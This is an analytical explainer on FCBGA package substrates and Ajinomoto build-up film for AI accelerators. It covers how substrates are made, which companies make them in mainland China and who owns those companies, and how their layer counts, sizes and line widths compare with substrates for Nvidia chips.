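# Chinese-made package substrates and substitutes for Ajinomoto build-up film

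## What do package substrates and build-up films do in an AI accelerator?

A package substrate is the small multilayer board between a chip and the circuit board. It carries signals and power between the two and gives the chip a stiff, flat base. Processors in PCs and servers sit on one, as do AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models. These chips use a flip-chip ball grid array (FCBGA) substrate, so named because the die lies face down on it and a grid of solder balls on the underside joins it to the circuit board. The substrate's copper layers are insulated by build-up film, a thin, partly cured resin film that the substrate maker laminates on sheet by sheet. Nearly all of this film comes from Ajinomoto, a Japanese seasoning company, which sells it as Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF). The name is a trademark, but people in the industry often use it for all build-up films.

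Several companies in mainland China make FCBGA substrates, and others are trying to make build-up film. Their progress matters because Chinese accelerators need both products and foreign governments could try to withhold either.

### From die to circuit board

A large accelerator contains many pieces of silicon, called dies. A lithography machine can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which limits the size of a single die, so designers who want more computing power put two or more side by side. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory dies, sits next to them. The processor dies and memory stacks are mounted on an interposer, a thin sheet of either silicon or resin with small silicon bridges inside. Its wiring is much finer than a substrate's.

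A signal going from a compute die to another accelerator in the same server first passes down into the interposer through a micro-bump, one of many thousands of tiny solder joints about 40 micrometres apart. Traffic between the compute die and its memory travels sideways through the interposer and never reaches the substrate. The outbound signal continues down through a larger bump into the substrate's top copper layer. These larger bumps are roughly 130 micrometres apart, while the pads on a circuit board are closer to a millimetre apart, so the substrate has to spread the connections out. The signal runs outward along a copper line, drops through a via (a copper-filled or copper-lined hole between layers), runs further out on another layer, crosses the core in the middle and leaves through a solder ball on the underside.

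The substrate also carries power from the circuit board up to the chip. An accelerator that draws 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts takes 1,250 amperes, so entire copper layers are used only to supply and return current. Fast signals also need a grounded copper layer above and below them to keep them from interfering with neighbouring signals. Bumps near the middle of the chip need additional layers because the lines from the outer rows block their way out. The substrate has to be larger than the interposer to leave room around it for capacitors and usually a stiffening frame, and its underside has to fit all the solder balls.

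Palliser's *味の素の価値の最大化* (roughly, "Maximising Ajinomoto's value"), a 2026 slide deck, gives sizes and layer counts for four chips. The layer counts include all copper layers, including those in the core. Palliser is an activist investor that wants Ajinomoto to raise its film prices, so it has an interest in showing growth. The figures are Palliser's own, not Nvidia's or Intel's.

| Chip | Substrate size (mm) | Area (mm²) | Layer count | Area, PC processor = 1 | Area × layers, PC processor = 1 |
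|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel PC processor | 42.5 × 37.5 | 1,594 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia Hopper | 55 × 55 | 3,025 | 12 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 80 × 75 | 6,000 | 14 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 155 × 75 | 11,625 | 18 | 7.3 | 13.1 |

The last two columns are calculated from the sizes and layer counts. Palliser prints multiples close to those in the final column but labels them as area, which overstates how much larger the substrates have become. The substrate still roughly doubled in area from Hopper, which has one large compute die, to Blackwell, which has two. *The ABF substrate data center roadmap* (Uko, 2026) links this growth in accelerator packages to both a supply shortage and new technical limits.

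### How a factory makes an FCBGA substrate

The factory makes many substrates together on a large sheet called a working panel, which it cuts apart only near the end. It starts with the core, the stiff centre of the substrate, which is a sheet of resin and glass cloth with copper on both faces. The factory drills holes through the core and lines them with copper in a plating bath to connect the two faces. It then plugs the holes with resin and etches the first wiring pattern into the copper on each side, giving the core two copper layers.

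Everything after that is build-up. One build-up pass goes as follows, on both faces of the panel:

1. A vacuum laminator presses film onto the panel. Heat softens the resin so that it flows into the gaps between the copper lines, and the vacuum keeps out air bubbles. An oven then hardens the resin further.
2. A laser burns small holes through the film, down to the copper underneath. On advanced substrates they are some 40 to 60 micrometres wide.
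3. The laser leaves a smear of resin at the bottom of each hole, which would block the electrical contact. A chemical bath removes it, a step called desmear, and at the same time roughens the film so that copper can grip it.
4. Another bath deposits a very thin layer of copper over the whole surface without using electric current. This is electroless copper. Resin does not conduct, and the later plating step needs a conducting surface.
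5. The maker covers the panel with resist, a light-sensitive film, exposes the wiring pattern onto it and washes the resist away wherever a copper line should go.
6. Electroplating grows copper in those open channels and fills the holes.
7. The maker strips off the rest of the resist and etches briefly, just long enough to remove the thin electroless copper between the lines.

Engineers call this a semi-additive process, since the lines grow in place. The older method starts with a thick copper foil and etches away everything except the lines, but the etching liquid also eats sideways under the resist, which limits how fine the lines can be. Makers state fineness as line width/spacing, so 9/12 μm means lines 9 micrometres wide with 12-micrometre gaps.

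After the last pass, the maker covers the panel with a solder mask, a protective coating with openings over the pads where solder must stick. It puts a thin finish on the exposed copper to stop it oxidising, then places tiny balls of solder, called micro-balls, on the pads that will meet the chip and melts them into place. The maker saws the panel into single substrates, then tests each one electrically and inspects it visually. The yield is the share of started substrates that pass. The good ones go to the company that assembles the package, often an OSAT (a contract company that packages and tests chips). The OSAT often chooses or recommends the substrate supplier, so a substrate maker may have to win over both the OSAT and the chip designer.

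Each layer of build-up film provides a flat insulating surface that a laser can drill cleanly and copper can stick to. The film is mostly epoxy resin and fine silica powder, without the glass cloth that stiffens the core. Board makers previously used insulating ink. According to Ajinomoto's company history page, *Sprinting a marathon*, the ink was slow to apply and dry and attracted impurities, and in 1996 a processor maker approached Ajinomoto about an insulator in film form. The company had been looking for uses for the by-products of its seasoning business since the 1970s. Chip packages have contained the film since 1999, according to the market-research firm TrendForce (2026).

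### Layers and passes

Each build-up pass normally adds one copper layer to the top of the panel and one to the bottom. A 20-layer substrate with a two-layer core therefore has 18 build-up layers, nine on each side, and takes nine passes. Engineers write this structure as 9-2-9. In general:

passes = (layer count − core layers) ÷ 2

The two sides have to match, because a lopsided stack bends as it heats and cools. The number of passes also depends on the core. With a four-layer core, the same 20 layers take only eight passes. The passes are the hard part, and a company that announces only a layer count hasn't disclosed how many it can do.

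The passes are done one after another on the same kinds of machine, so a panel that needs eight passes takes up about twice as much of a factory's build-up capacity as one that needs four. If the substrates for all the chips in Palliser's list have two-layer cores, the PC processor needs four passes, Hopper five, Blackwell six and Rubin Ultra eight.

Size makes the difference much larger. A common working panel measures about 510 by 515 millimetres. Ignoring margins and saw cuts, it has room for 156 of the PC substrates, 36 of Blackwell's or 18 of Rubin Ultra's. With size included, a single Rubin Ultra substrate takes about 17 times as much build-up work as a PC substrate and nearly 15 times as much film. These rough figures leave out scrap, which is heavier on large substrates because a fault in any one pass can ruin the whole piece. A factory's capacity in panels is therefore a poor guide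 to how many accelerators it could supply, unless one knows which substrates are on the panels.

### Simpler substrates

Chinese production and sales figures often cover "IC substrates" as a whole, a category that includes two simpler families.

FCCSP (flip-chip chip-scale package) substrates also carry a die face down, but a small one, typically a smartphone processor or a radio chip. They have perhaps two to five copper layers and are rarely much more than 20 millimetres across. Wire-bond substrates, used mainly for memory chips, carry the die face up, and fine gold wires connect its edges to the substrate. They also have only a few layers, and their lines are usually coarser.

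Both families normally use BT resin (bismaleimide triazine) reinforced with glass fibre. They do not depend on build-up film, so a film shortage would not affect most of their production. Making millions of them also doesn't show that a factory can laminate, drill and plate film nine times on a large panel. FCBGA substrates made up only a little over a quarter of the mainland Chinese substrate market by value in 2025. Their share by number of panels would be smaller still, because a panel of FCBGA substrates sells for several times as much as a panel of the simpler kinds.

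Even a figure for FCBGA substrates alone covers more than AI accelerators. These substrates are also used in laptops, network switches and driver-assistance systems in cars, and many of those are much smaller than an accelerator's and have fewer layers. A sizeable FCBGA maker can therefore sell little or nothing for AI.

### Two separate dependencies

Ajinomoto supplies about 95% of the world's build-up film. The figure comes from the company, whose then president, Taro Fujie, told The Worldfolio that its share was "more than 95 percent". Outside estimates are close to this: GII Research's *ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film)* puts Ajinomoto's share at 96.4%, and the Japanese business magazine Diamond gives its rival Sekisui Chemical about 5%. For chips in AI data centres, Palliser puts Ajinomoto's share at about 100%.

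Film and finished substrates are different businesses, but the trade press often uses "ABF capacity" to mean capacity for substrates made with the film. The film business needs little capital. Palliser says Ajinomoto can add about 50% to its capacity by 2030 for roughly ¥25 billion. The investment blogger nikhs estimates in *ABF* that a single new substrate plant costs $800 million to $1.2 billion and then needs 30 to 36 months of qualification, the customer's testing of a supplier or material before volume purchases. Those figures come from a secondary source, but they fit the structure of the two industries. There are several makers of advanced substrates, mostly in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, and only one dominant maker of film.

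Chinese accelerator designers depend first on finished substrates. If no mainland factory can make the one they need, they have to buy it abroad, where other buyers have already reserved much of the supply. *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and the largest cloud companies have reserved capacity through 2028 and are pressing suppliers to plan expansions for 2029 and 2030. Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material* reports that Ajinomoto said in June 2026 it could meet demand for the film through 2030.

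Building substrate factories in China does not remove the dependence on film, which is one step earlier in the supply chain. Whether Ajinomoto delivers the film matters far more than its price. Palliser estimates that the film accounts for less than 0.1% of the selling price of a Blackwell chip, which it puts at $30,000 to $40,000, so an accelerator contains less than $40 worth. By August 2026, Ajinomoto had reportedly told mainland customers that it would cut their supply by 30% (James, 2026, *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*).

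Restrictions on film and on finished substrates would therefore affect different companies. A Chinese chip designer that buys finished substrates from Taiwan buys no film, so a cut in film deliveries to the mainland would not directly affect its supply, but a ban on substrate sales would stop it. A designer that buys from a mainland factory would not be affected by the substrate ban, but it needs that factory to keep getting film.

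## Who makes flip-chip substrates in mainland China, and who owns the makers?

The three largest makers of FCBGA substrates in mainland China belong to companies based elsewhere. Unimicron of Taiwan controls the largest, AT&S of Austria appears to own the second, and Zhen Ding, also of Taiwan, controls the third. Chinese-owned makers, meaning those that mainland shareholders control, rank lower. One of them, Shennan Circuits, probably sells more package substrates overall than any other maker on the mainland, but most of its substrates are simpler than FCBGA.

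The consultancy Frost & Sullivan compiled the ranking for Qunce Technology, Unimicron's mainland subsidiary. Qunce paid RMB600,000 for the market report, which it used in its June 2026 application to list its shares in Hong Kong.

| Rank by 2025 FCBGA revenue | Owner | Main FCBGA site | Market share | FCBGA revenue (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qunce Technology | Unimicron (Taiwan) | Suzhou | 25.3% | 1,954 |
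| Unnamed, fits AT&S | AT&S (Austria) | Chongqing | 20.9% | about 1,600 |
| Unnamed, fits Leading Interconnect | Zhen Ding (Taiwan) | Shenzhen | 12.5% | 967 |

Frost & Sullivan names only its client, but it describes the second company as the subsidiary of a business founded in 1987 and listed in Vienna, which fits AT&S. The revenue given here for AT&S is its market share multiplied by the total market size.

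The third company can be identified from its accounts as a Zhen Ding subsidiary with plants in Shenzhen and Qinhuangdao. Its full name is Leading Interconnect Semiconductor Technology (Shenzhen) Co., Ltd., according to a company statement in I-Connect007's *Zhen Ding Board Approves Subsidiary Leading Technology’s Hong Kong Listing Plan* (2026). The subsidiary filed its own listing application in Hong Kong in July 2026 and reported FCBGA revenue of RMB967 million for 2025. That is close to the RMB963 million implied by a 12.5% share of Frost & Sullivan's RMB7.7 billion market. Its total revenue of RMB2,829 million is also close to the RMB2,833 million implied by a 10.3% share of the market for all package substrates.

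### Unimicron's business in Suzhou

Unimicron has made package substrates since 1997 and set up Qunce Technology in Suzhou in 2005. According to *History, Development and Corporate Structure*, a chapter of Qunce's listing application, the Samoan holding company UHL owns 88.65% of Qunce. Unimicron owns about 89% of UHL, which gives it roughly 79% of Qunce. Three mainland investors bought about 3% of Qunce in late 2025 for RMB140 million. Most of the remaining shares belong to partnerships and a company that hold them for staff of Qunce and Unimicron.

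Qunce Technology began making FCBGA substrates in 2020. It has two FCBGA factories in Suzhou, and a plant in Huangshi, Hubei province, does the early production steps for them. In 2023 the company started volume production of substrates for accelerator-type packages with an interposer. It reports that a customer certified its large substrates, 100 millimetres or more, for production in 2025.

Qunce's FCBGA revenue grew from RMB1,471 million in 2023 to RMB1,981 million in 2024, then fell slightly to RMB1,954 million in 2025. The number of substrates sold rose 16% in 2025, to 17.2 million, but the average price fell from RMB133 to RMB114. The average depends partly on which products customers ordered, and such a low figure means large accelerator substrates can only have been a small share of the number sold. In the first four months of 2026, Qunce sold 7.6 million FCBGA substrates, 92.5% more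 than a year earlier.

The company earned a profit of RMB647 million on total revenue of RMB3.6 billion in 2025, compared with a profit of RMB924 million in 2024. It declared RMB2.8 billion in dividends in 2025, more than its combined profit for 2023 through 2025. Most of the dividends were owed to Unimicron, its Taiwanese owner.

Some companies that use the substrates have helped pay for the factories through deposits that reserve capacity, though they usually buy the substrates through an OSAT. At the end of 2025 Qunce still held RMB3.1 billion in refundable deposits and had not yet counted a further RMB445 million of capacity payments as revenue. Together, these sums were nearly twice its FCBGA revenue for the year.

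Unimicron and Qunce have also divided up their customers. After the listing, Unimicron's other companies will not sell package substrates to customers established in mainland China, apart from some exceptions in a non-competition deed. A Chinese chip designer that wants a Unimicron substrate would normally have to buy it from Qunce. The division has been less clear until now, as Qunce has bought some finished substrates from Unimicron's other companies and resold them. A small part of its revenue therefore comes from substrates its own factories did not make.

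Qunce would spend most of the money from the listing on more FCBGA capacity. It is building a third site in Kunshan, near Suzhou, where it plans 46,000 square metres of production area with cleanrooms, and it wants another 8,000 in Suzhou. From 2027 to 2029 it intends to buy three sets of copper-plating equipment and 109 sets of other equipment, including laser drills and laminators.

According to the application, the resulting increase would be around 200 million FCBGA substrates a year from 2028 to 2030. That figure is hard to believe. It is almost 12 times what Qunce sold in 2025, and at the 2025 average price it would bring in about RMB23 billion a year, nearly as much as Frost & Sullivan expects the whole mainland market to be worth in 2030. It may be a misprint, and the equipment list is a better guide to the company's plans.

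### Zhen Ding's subsidiary in Shenzhen

Leading Interconnect (Leading) is growing much faster than Qunce, from a smaller base. It is the package-substrate business of Zhen Ding, which mainly makes circuit boards. Leading makes FCBGA substrates in Shenzhen, where volume production began in 2024, and simpler substrates in Qinhuangdao.

| Period | FCBGA revenue (RMB million) | AI and high-performance computing, share of total sales | Net profit or loss (RMB million) |
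|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 128 | 2.3% | −753 |
| 2024 | 538 | 17.6% | −405 |
| 2025 | 967 | 25.3% | −329 |
| January–March 2026 | 372 | 32.6% | +50 |

Leading's sales for AI and high-performance computing are the most direct evidence that a mainland factory is selling into the AI market. They rose from RMB27 million in 2023 to RMB716 million in 2025. Leading lists only FCBGA substrates for this use, so these sales probably made up about three quarters of its FCBGA revenue in 2025.

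Besides accelerators, the category includes processors for general-purpose servers and cloud computing. The customer list doesn't show which chips the substrates went under, because Leading sells mostly to OSATs. Its largest customer, a Taiwanese OSAT, accounted for 36% of revenue in 2025, and a mainland OSAT listed in Shenzhen accounted for 25%. Some of these substrates may well be under Chinese accelerators, but the accounts give no amount.

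Leading lost almost RMB1.5 billion over the three years. It built the Shenzhen factory well ahead of demand and has been installing the machines in stages, so the cost of a large plant has been spread over a small volume of sales. The original cost of its plant, land rights and other long-term assets rose from RMB5.5 billion at the start of 2023 to RMB8.8 billion in March 2026. Depreciation on property and equipment alone was RMB742 million in 2025, more than twice that year's loss.

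The company's gross profit in early 2026 came mainly from smartphone-type substrates (FCCSP), which brought in RMB112 million of the quarter's RMB147 million at a gross margin of 36%. FCBGA substrates brought in RMB28 million at a margin of 7.5%, after gross losses in each of the three previous years.

A second Shenzhen plant with the same design capacity as the first should start production in early 2027, and Leading plans several more after that. The Hong Kong listing would help pay for them. Leading would issue new shares of up to 15%, according to Zhen Ding's *Announcement of Board Approval for Subsidiary Leading Semiconductor Technology (Shenzhen) Co., Ltd* (2026).

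Leading says it can build a large substrate plant on the mainland and start volume production within two to two and a half years. Frost & Sullivan estimates that this takes about five years elsewhere. If both figures are roughly right, mainland sites have an advantage in a shortage, whoever owns them. A new plant must still get through customer qualification, which Frost & Sullivan estimates takes two to four years for substrates used under high-performance processors.

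Leading and its parent, Zhen Ding, jointly own certain important patents. Leading's lawyers advise that it can use them without restriction and that Zhen Ding can't end those rights on its own. Leading could therefore keep using the patents if the two companies separated, but engineers in Taiwan might know things about running a production line that the patents don't cover.

### AT&S and other foreign-owned plants

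AT&S has made package substrates in Chongqing since 2016. Its mainland business had about RMB1.6 billion of FCBGA revenue in 2025, which places it between Qunce and Leading. AT&S also has a substrate plant in Kulim, Malaysia, so it can add capacity outside China, whereas Qunce and Leading have committed to expanding at mainland sites.

Taiwan's Nan Ya PCB also makes FCBGA substrates on the mainland, in Kunshan. It does not appear among the top three, so its mainland FCBGA revenue in 2025 should be below Leading's RMB967 million.

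These plants give mainland customers a nearby source of FCBGA substrates, but their owners answer to shareholders and governments outside the mainland. A plant's location and its owner's nationality can matter separately under export controls, as discussed in a later section.

### Chinese-owned makers

Shennan Circuits is the largest of the Chinese-owned makers. Its controlling shareholder is AVIC, the state-owned aviation group. Frost & Sullivan ranks a Shenzhen-listed circuit-board company founded in 1984 as the leader in package substrates overall, with 15.1% of the market in 2025, or about RMB4.2 billion. That description fits Shennan.

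Shennan is not in the FCBGA top three, so its FCBGA revenue must have been lower than Leading's RMB967 million, which is less than a quarter of Shennan's substrate sales. It is also not in the top three for FCCSP, where the third-ranked company had revenue of only about RMB1.1 billion. Together, the rankings imply that around half or more of Shennan's substrate revenue comes from wire-bond and other substrates outside the two flip-chip families. China's largest domestic substrate company therefore still mainly supplies products that need no build-up film.

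Shennan plans to raise up to RMB4.88 billion by selling new shares and to put most of it into a RMB4.54 billion "AI computing circuit" project in Wuxi, according to TrendForce's *China’s PCB Makers Post Record-High Investment on AI Demand* (2026). The project is apparently for printed circuit boards rather than package substrates, since the article is about circuit boards and Shennan's FCBGA production is in Guangzhou. More than 20 Chinese board makers announced expansions in the first half of 2026, but it would be a mistake to count that spending as FCBGA capacity.

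Gao (2026), in *China Circuit Board Makers at the Chokepoint of the AI Race*, is more optimistic about Shennan. In the column, Gao puts the company's unit cost for advanced chip carriers 18% below that of Taiwanese leaders such as Unimicron. Gao also writes that Huawei is moving up to 30% of its orders for high-end base-station substrates to mainland suppliers, including Shennan, but gives no source for either figure. Such orders could plausibly help a domestic maker gain experience, since a large customer with reason to worry about foreign supply may be patient with a new supplier. That experience would be with substrates for base-station chips, though, not AI accelerators.

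Fastprint (Xingsen in Chinese), a privately controlled company listed in Shenzhen, has FCBGA lines in Guangzhou and Zhuhai. In an exhibition profile, the company describes its FCBGA project as aiming for the highest level in China and filling a gap in the domestic chip industry. This is promotional material about the project's aims and doesn't show that the company has sold any FCBGA substrates. The company has a longer record in simpler chip-scale substrates for memory, radio and processor chips, with about ten years of work according to the same profile.

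Access Semiconductor, in Zhuhai, started in 2006 as a joint venture between China's Founder group and the Israeli company Amitec. Like Shennan and Fastprint, it ranks below Leading in FCBGA. Even if all three had been just behind Leading in 2025, their combined FCBGA revenue would have been under RMB2.9 billion, compared with about RMB4.5 billion for the three foreign-owned leaders. There is no evidence in the rankings that they came close to RMB2.9 billion.

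### What the market shares measure

Frost & Sullivan gets the 25.3%, 20.9% and 12.5% by dividing each maker's total FCBGA revenue, including exports, by what mainland customers buy. These figures are therefore higher than the share of mainland demand that each company supplies.

Customers incorporated outside the mainland accounted for 43% of Leading's total revenue in 2025. If its FCBGA sales divided the same way, about RMB550 million of them went to mainland customers, and Leading met around 7% of mainland demand, not the 12.5% obtained by counting all its FCBGA sales. Place of incorporation is only a rough guide to whether a substrate serves mainland demand, because a Taiwanese OSAT may buy a substrate, package a Chinese designer's chip on it and send the finished part back to China.

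The effect could be greater for AT&S. If it exported everything it made in Chongqing, the same method would still give it 20.9% of the mainland market. Qunce's figure is probably closer to its actual share of demand, since it sells mainly to mainland customers and only about 10% of its 2025 revenue came from sales to Unimicron's other companies.

The remaining 41.3%, which Frost & Sullivan labels "others", is mainland demand minus the top three makers' total sales. Those sales include exports, which make the remainder smaller without meeting any mainland demand. The remainder also includes imports. For both reasons, it can't be used to estimate how much Chinese-owned makers sell or how much China still buys abroad.

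The size of the market is uncertain too. Frost & Sullivan supplied the figures for both Qunce's application and Leading's, which came a month later. Qunce's application gives the mainland FCBGA market as RMB7.7 billion. Leading's gives the world market as about $7.8 billion in 2025, with the mainland accounting for about 18%. That is $1.4 billion, or around RMB10 billion, about 30% more than the figure in Qunce's application. Using the larger figure, Qunce's share would be about 19% and Leading's a little under 10%.

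The two forecasts differ even more. Qunce's application has mainland FCBGA demand growing by about 25% a year to reach RMB23.9 billion in 2030. Leading's has it growing by 13% a year, while demand elsewhere grows by 21%. Each forecast suits the company that presented it, since Qunce will depend on mainland customers after its listing and Leading is telling investors that it will win more business abroad. Different definitions might explain some of the gap, but neither forecast deserves much trust.

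The ranking of the makers is more reliable, because it depends on their revenue and not on the size of the market. Both applications rank Leading third among mainland FCBGA makers. Their agreement is only partial confirmation, since the same consultancy produced both rankings, but the revenue figures for Qunce and Leading come from company accounts.

### State support

The Chinese government treats package substrates as part of the chip industry. Its rules for chip-industry tax relief in 2025 include substrates among the key materials. Its 2025–2026 growth plan for electronics manufacturing supports innovation in integrated circuits and closer coordination along the supply chain.

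Foreign-owned makers can also get tax breaks. Qunce Technology first received national high-tech status in 2012. The status entitles a company to a 15% income tax rate instead of the usual 25%. Qunce's tax bill for 2025 was about 15% of its pre-tax profit, roughly RMB75 million less than it would have paid at the full rate.

Direct grants look small where the accounts show them. Leading recorded RMB56 million in government grants from 2023 to 2025, mostly from local governments and for investment, expansion and technical upgrades. It relied much more on borrowing. In 2025 alone it paid interest of RMB132 million on bank loans and RMB75 million on loans from related companies. Cheap land or low-interest loans from state banks would not show up as grants, so total support could be higher.

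The state has a more direct role at Shennan, which it controls through AVIC. It could decide that a domestic supply of FCBGA substrates is worth years of poor returns. Commercial owners have less reason to accept them, although Zhen Ding has already kept Leading going through three years of losses because it expected AI demand to fill Leading's factory.

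## How far behind are mainland substrates in layer count, size and line width?

According to their makers' specifications, the most advanced substrates from mainland China have more layers and cover a larger area than the one under Nvidia's Blackwell. But those specifications mostly describe what a factory can make, and the substrates it sells are often simpler. Fastprint, one of the main Chinese-owned makers, still does not make FCBGA substrates in large volumes.

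### What the makers say they can produce

Zhen Ding's subsidiary Leading gives the most detail. For AI and high-performance computing, it offers FCBGA substrates with 8 to 26 layers and bodies 35 to 120 mm across. Line width and spacing go down to 9/12 μm, and laser-drilled vias go down to 40 μm.

Shennan Circuits mass-produces substrates with up to 22 layers and is developing and sampling substrates with 24 or more, according to SMM's *Shennan Circuits Reports Strong PCB, Packaging Substrate Business Growth & Project Progress* (2026), which summarizes a company briefing for investors. In mid-2025, Shennan's limit was 20 layers, and it was developing substrates with 22 to 26. The limit has risen by two layers in about a year, an increase that normally takes one more build-up pass.

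In its May 2026 answers to investors, Fastprint gives its limits as 20 layers, 9/12 μm lines and bodies 120 millimetres square. *興森科技(002436.SZ)*, a notice dated 14 August from the financial news service Gelonghui (格隆匯), reports the same layer count and line width. The notice is probably from 2025 or earlier, since it gives lower yields than the company did in May 2026, so these two limits don't seem to have changed recently.

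Soochow Securities (东吴证券, 2025) names Unimicron, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Ibiden among the five companies that hold more than half of the substrate market. Ibiden, a Japanese company, has long been Nvidia's main substrate supplier. The table compares the mainland makers with two substrates that foreign makers deliver for Nvidia, using Palliser's sizes and layer counts. The leading makers can produce substrates at least as advanced as these two.

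| Maker or product | Date of figures | Layer count | Body size (mm) | Line width/spacing (μm) | Smallest via (μm) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading, full AI range | July 2026 | up to 26 | up to 120 × 120 | 9/12 | 40 | Says it can produce in volume |
| Leading, large substrates | July 2026 | 24 or more | 100 × 100 | – | – | Says it can produce in volume |
| Leading, next generation | July 2026 | 28 or more | 138 × 138 | – | – | Development |
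| Qunce (Unimicron) | 2025 | – | 100 or more | – | – | Customer-approved |
| Shennan | May 2026 | up to 22 | – | – | – | Volume production |
| Shennan, next generation | May 2026 | 24 or more | – | – | – | Sample |
| Fastprint | May 2026 | up to 20 | up to 120 × 120 | 9/12 | – | Small batches |
| Nvidia Blackwell (foreign makers) | 2026 | 14 | 80 × 75 | – | – | Volume production |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra (foreign makers) | 2026 | 18 | 155 × 75 | – | – | Planned for 2027 |

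A dash means that the statement a row is based on doesn't give the figure. It is unclear where AT&S's Chongqing plant and Access Semiconductor stand on these measures.

The limits in each row may come from different products. For example, Fastprint's 20 layers and 120-millimetre body may not belong to the same substrate. A large substrate with few layers is much easier to make than one that is both large and thick, so the most informative mainland entry is Leading's 100-millimetre square with 24 or more layers. However, Leading says only that its technology will "enable the mass production" of such substrates, not that it ships them.

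Leading is more definite about complex packages in general, reporting large-scale production of substrates for packages that stack chips or place them side by side on an interposer. Frost & Sullivan says it was the first mainland maker to mass-produce substrates for packages of 11 or more chips. Blackwell has ten, counting two compute dies and eight memory stacks. The comparison somewhat overstates Leading's capability, because some server processors also combine a dozen or so small dies without needing an interposer or high-bandwidth memory.

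### What Leading actually sells

A rough estimate from Leading's factory figures is that its FCBGA substrates average about 14 layers. The Shenzhen plant's output in 2025 was 727,000 panels, but the company sold only 123,000 panels of FCBGA substrates. Leading measures output at the build-up stage, so it probably counts a panel again on each build-up pass. If so, it ran 5.9 passes for every panel sold. Each pass adds one layer to each side of the panel, so 5.9 passes add about 12 layers to a two-layer core.

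The true average is probably lower, since output includes panels that Leading scrapped or had not yet sold. At the company's Qinhuangdao plants, which make simpler substrates, output in 2025 was 17% higher than sales. Those plants measure output at surface treatment, which a panel should normally go through once, so the difference should reflect scrapped and unsold panels. If Shenzhen also processed 17% more panels than it sold, its average would be five passes, or 12 layers. The scrap rate for FCBGA substrates is likely to be higher, which would lower the average further.

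An average of at most 12 to 14 layers is still respectable, since it is in the range of Hopper and Blackwell even though it includes substrates for PCs, cars and network equipment. But Leading's 26-layer substrates can only be a small part of its output, and there is no sign that their share is growing. The ratio of output to sales was the same in early 2026 as in 2025, and the average price per panel has stayed close to RMB7,900 since 2024, although AI and high-performance computing made up a growing share of sales. Falling prices for comparable products could have hidden some improvement in the product mix.

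At Fastprint, sales lag much further behind capability. Its FCBGA substrates were not yet in large-volume production in the first half of 2026, according to its *2026 年半年度报告* (half-year report, 2026). Sample orders had risen sharply, and large substrates with many layers made up a growing share of them. By then Fastprint had invested RMB3.0 billion in the Guangzhou FCBGA project, and running the FCBGA business cost it RMB329 million in those six months.

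An investor at the May briefing put the Guangzhou subsidiary's 2025 revenue at RMB27 million, down from RMB35 million the year before, and the company did not dispute the figures. At Leading's average price, that would buy about 3,400 panels. Fastprint said a customer audits the factory, then tries samples and tests their reliability, before placing volume orders. The timing also depends on when the customer's own chip goes into volume production, so a maker can have its machines and process ready and still sell very little.

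### Aligning the layers

Each new layer must line up with the one below so that its vias land on copper pads. Leading can drill 40-micrometre vias over 60-micrometre pads. When a via is perfectly centred, the pad extends 10 micrometres beyond it on every side. The company gives its alignment accuracy as ±10 micrometres, which leaves no margin at this via size. A larger error would put part of the via over resin, weakening the joint or bringing the copper too close to a neighbouring line.

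The edge of a working panel is about 255 millimetres from its centre, so if the panel shrinks by just 0.004% in the oven, the pads at its edge move by 10 micrometres. Each build-up pass heats the panel again, and the resin, copper and glass cloth do not return to exactly the same dimensions.

Makers correct for panel distortion by measuring reference marks on the panel before each exposure and rescaling the next pattern to fit. Leading uses steppers for its finest patterns. These expose the panel one area at a time, so they can correct each area separately. Uneven distortion within an area is harder to correct, and large substrates are more prone to it.

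Alignment errors also build up as layers are added. If a maker aligned each layer only with the one below, random errors of equal size would add up to a total that typically grows with the square root of the number of passes. Leading's 26-layer substrates probably have two-layer cores and take 12 passes, since the company is still developing multi-layer cores and the lamination machines for them. The outermost layer would then typically be about 3.5 times as far out of line with the core as the first. Aligning to marks deeper in the stack limits this drift, but the maker must then keep those marks readable under several layers of film.

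### Keeping a large substrate flat

Substrates bend because their materials expand by different amounts when heated. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree, copper by about 17, and most build-up films by more than copper. Suppose a finished substrate expands by 12 parts per million per degree more than the silicon attached to it. If the package cools by 200 degrees after soldering, the substrate would, if free to move, shrink 60 micrometres more than the silicon at a solder joint 25 millimetres from the centre. The joint holds the two together, so the package bends.

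The substrate can also bend before anyone attaches a chip. Copper covers more of some layers than others, and small differences between the top and bottom halves make the board bow as it cools. A bowed substrate leaves some bumps short of their pads and squeezes others together. The bumps are less than 100 micrometres tall, so the substrate has to be nearly flat.

The problem grows faster than the substrate does. For a gentle, even curve, the height of the bow is roughly

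bow = length² ÷ (8 × radius of curvature)

Leading says it keeps warpage within 0.1%. If that means 0.1% of the side length, a 55-millimetre substrate, the size of Hopper's, can bow by up to 55 micrometres. With the same curvature, a 120-millimetre substrate would bow by about 260 micrometres, more than twice the 120 micrometres the limit would allow. The larger substrate therefore has to curve less than half as much, even with no added layers.

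A thicker core is the simplest remedy, because doubling a core's thickness makes it about eight times as stiff. But this also doubles the length of the drilled holes that carry power and signals through the core, which increases electrical losses and makes the holes harder to plate evenly. Leading, whose cores are 0.15 to 1.6 millimetres thick, combines stiff cores with low-expansion materials and a symmetrical stack of layers. Its multi-layer cores, which replace one thick core with several thin boards, are meant for large packages with high power consumption.

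Comparing only the longest sides of a 120-millimetre square substrate and Rubin Ultra's, which is 155 millimetres long, overstates the difference for warpage. The square substrate has a larger area and almost as long a diagonal, at 170 millimetres against 172. A long, narrow package still causes its own assembly problems, because it bends mainly along one direction and the equipment has to hold it flat there.

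### Making fine lines stick

Finer lines reduce the number of layers a chip needs. With bumps 130 μm apart and pads 60 μm wide, the gap between neighbouring pads is 70 μm. Two 9/12 μm lines fit in that gap because they take up 54 μm including spacing, but three would need 75 μm. Three 8/8 μm lines do fit, so a designer could bring out 50% more signals on the same layer.

Leading has reached 8/8 μm only in samples. Most of the space saved by moving from 9/12 to 8/8 comes from cutting the gap between lines by a third. A speck of dust or trace of leftover copper that is harmless in a 12 μm gap can cause a short circuit in an 8 μm gap.

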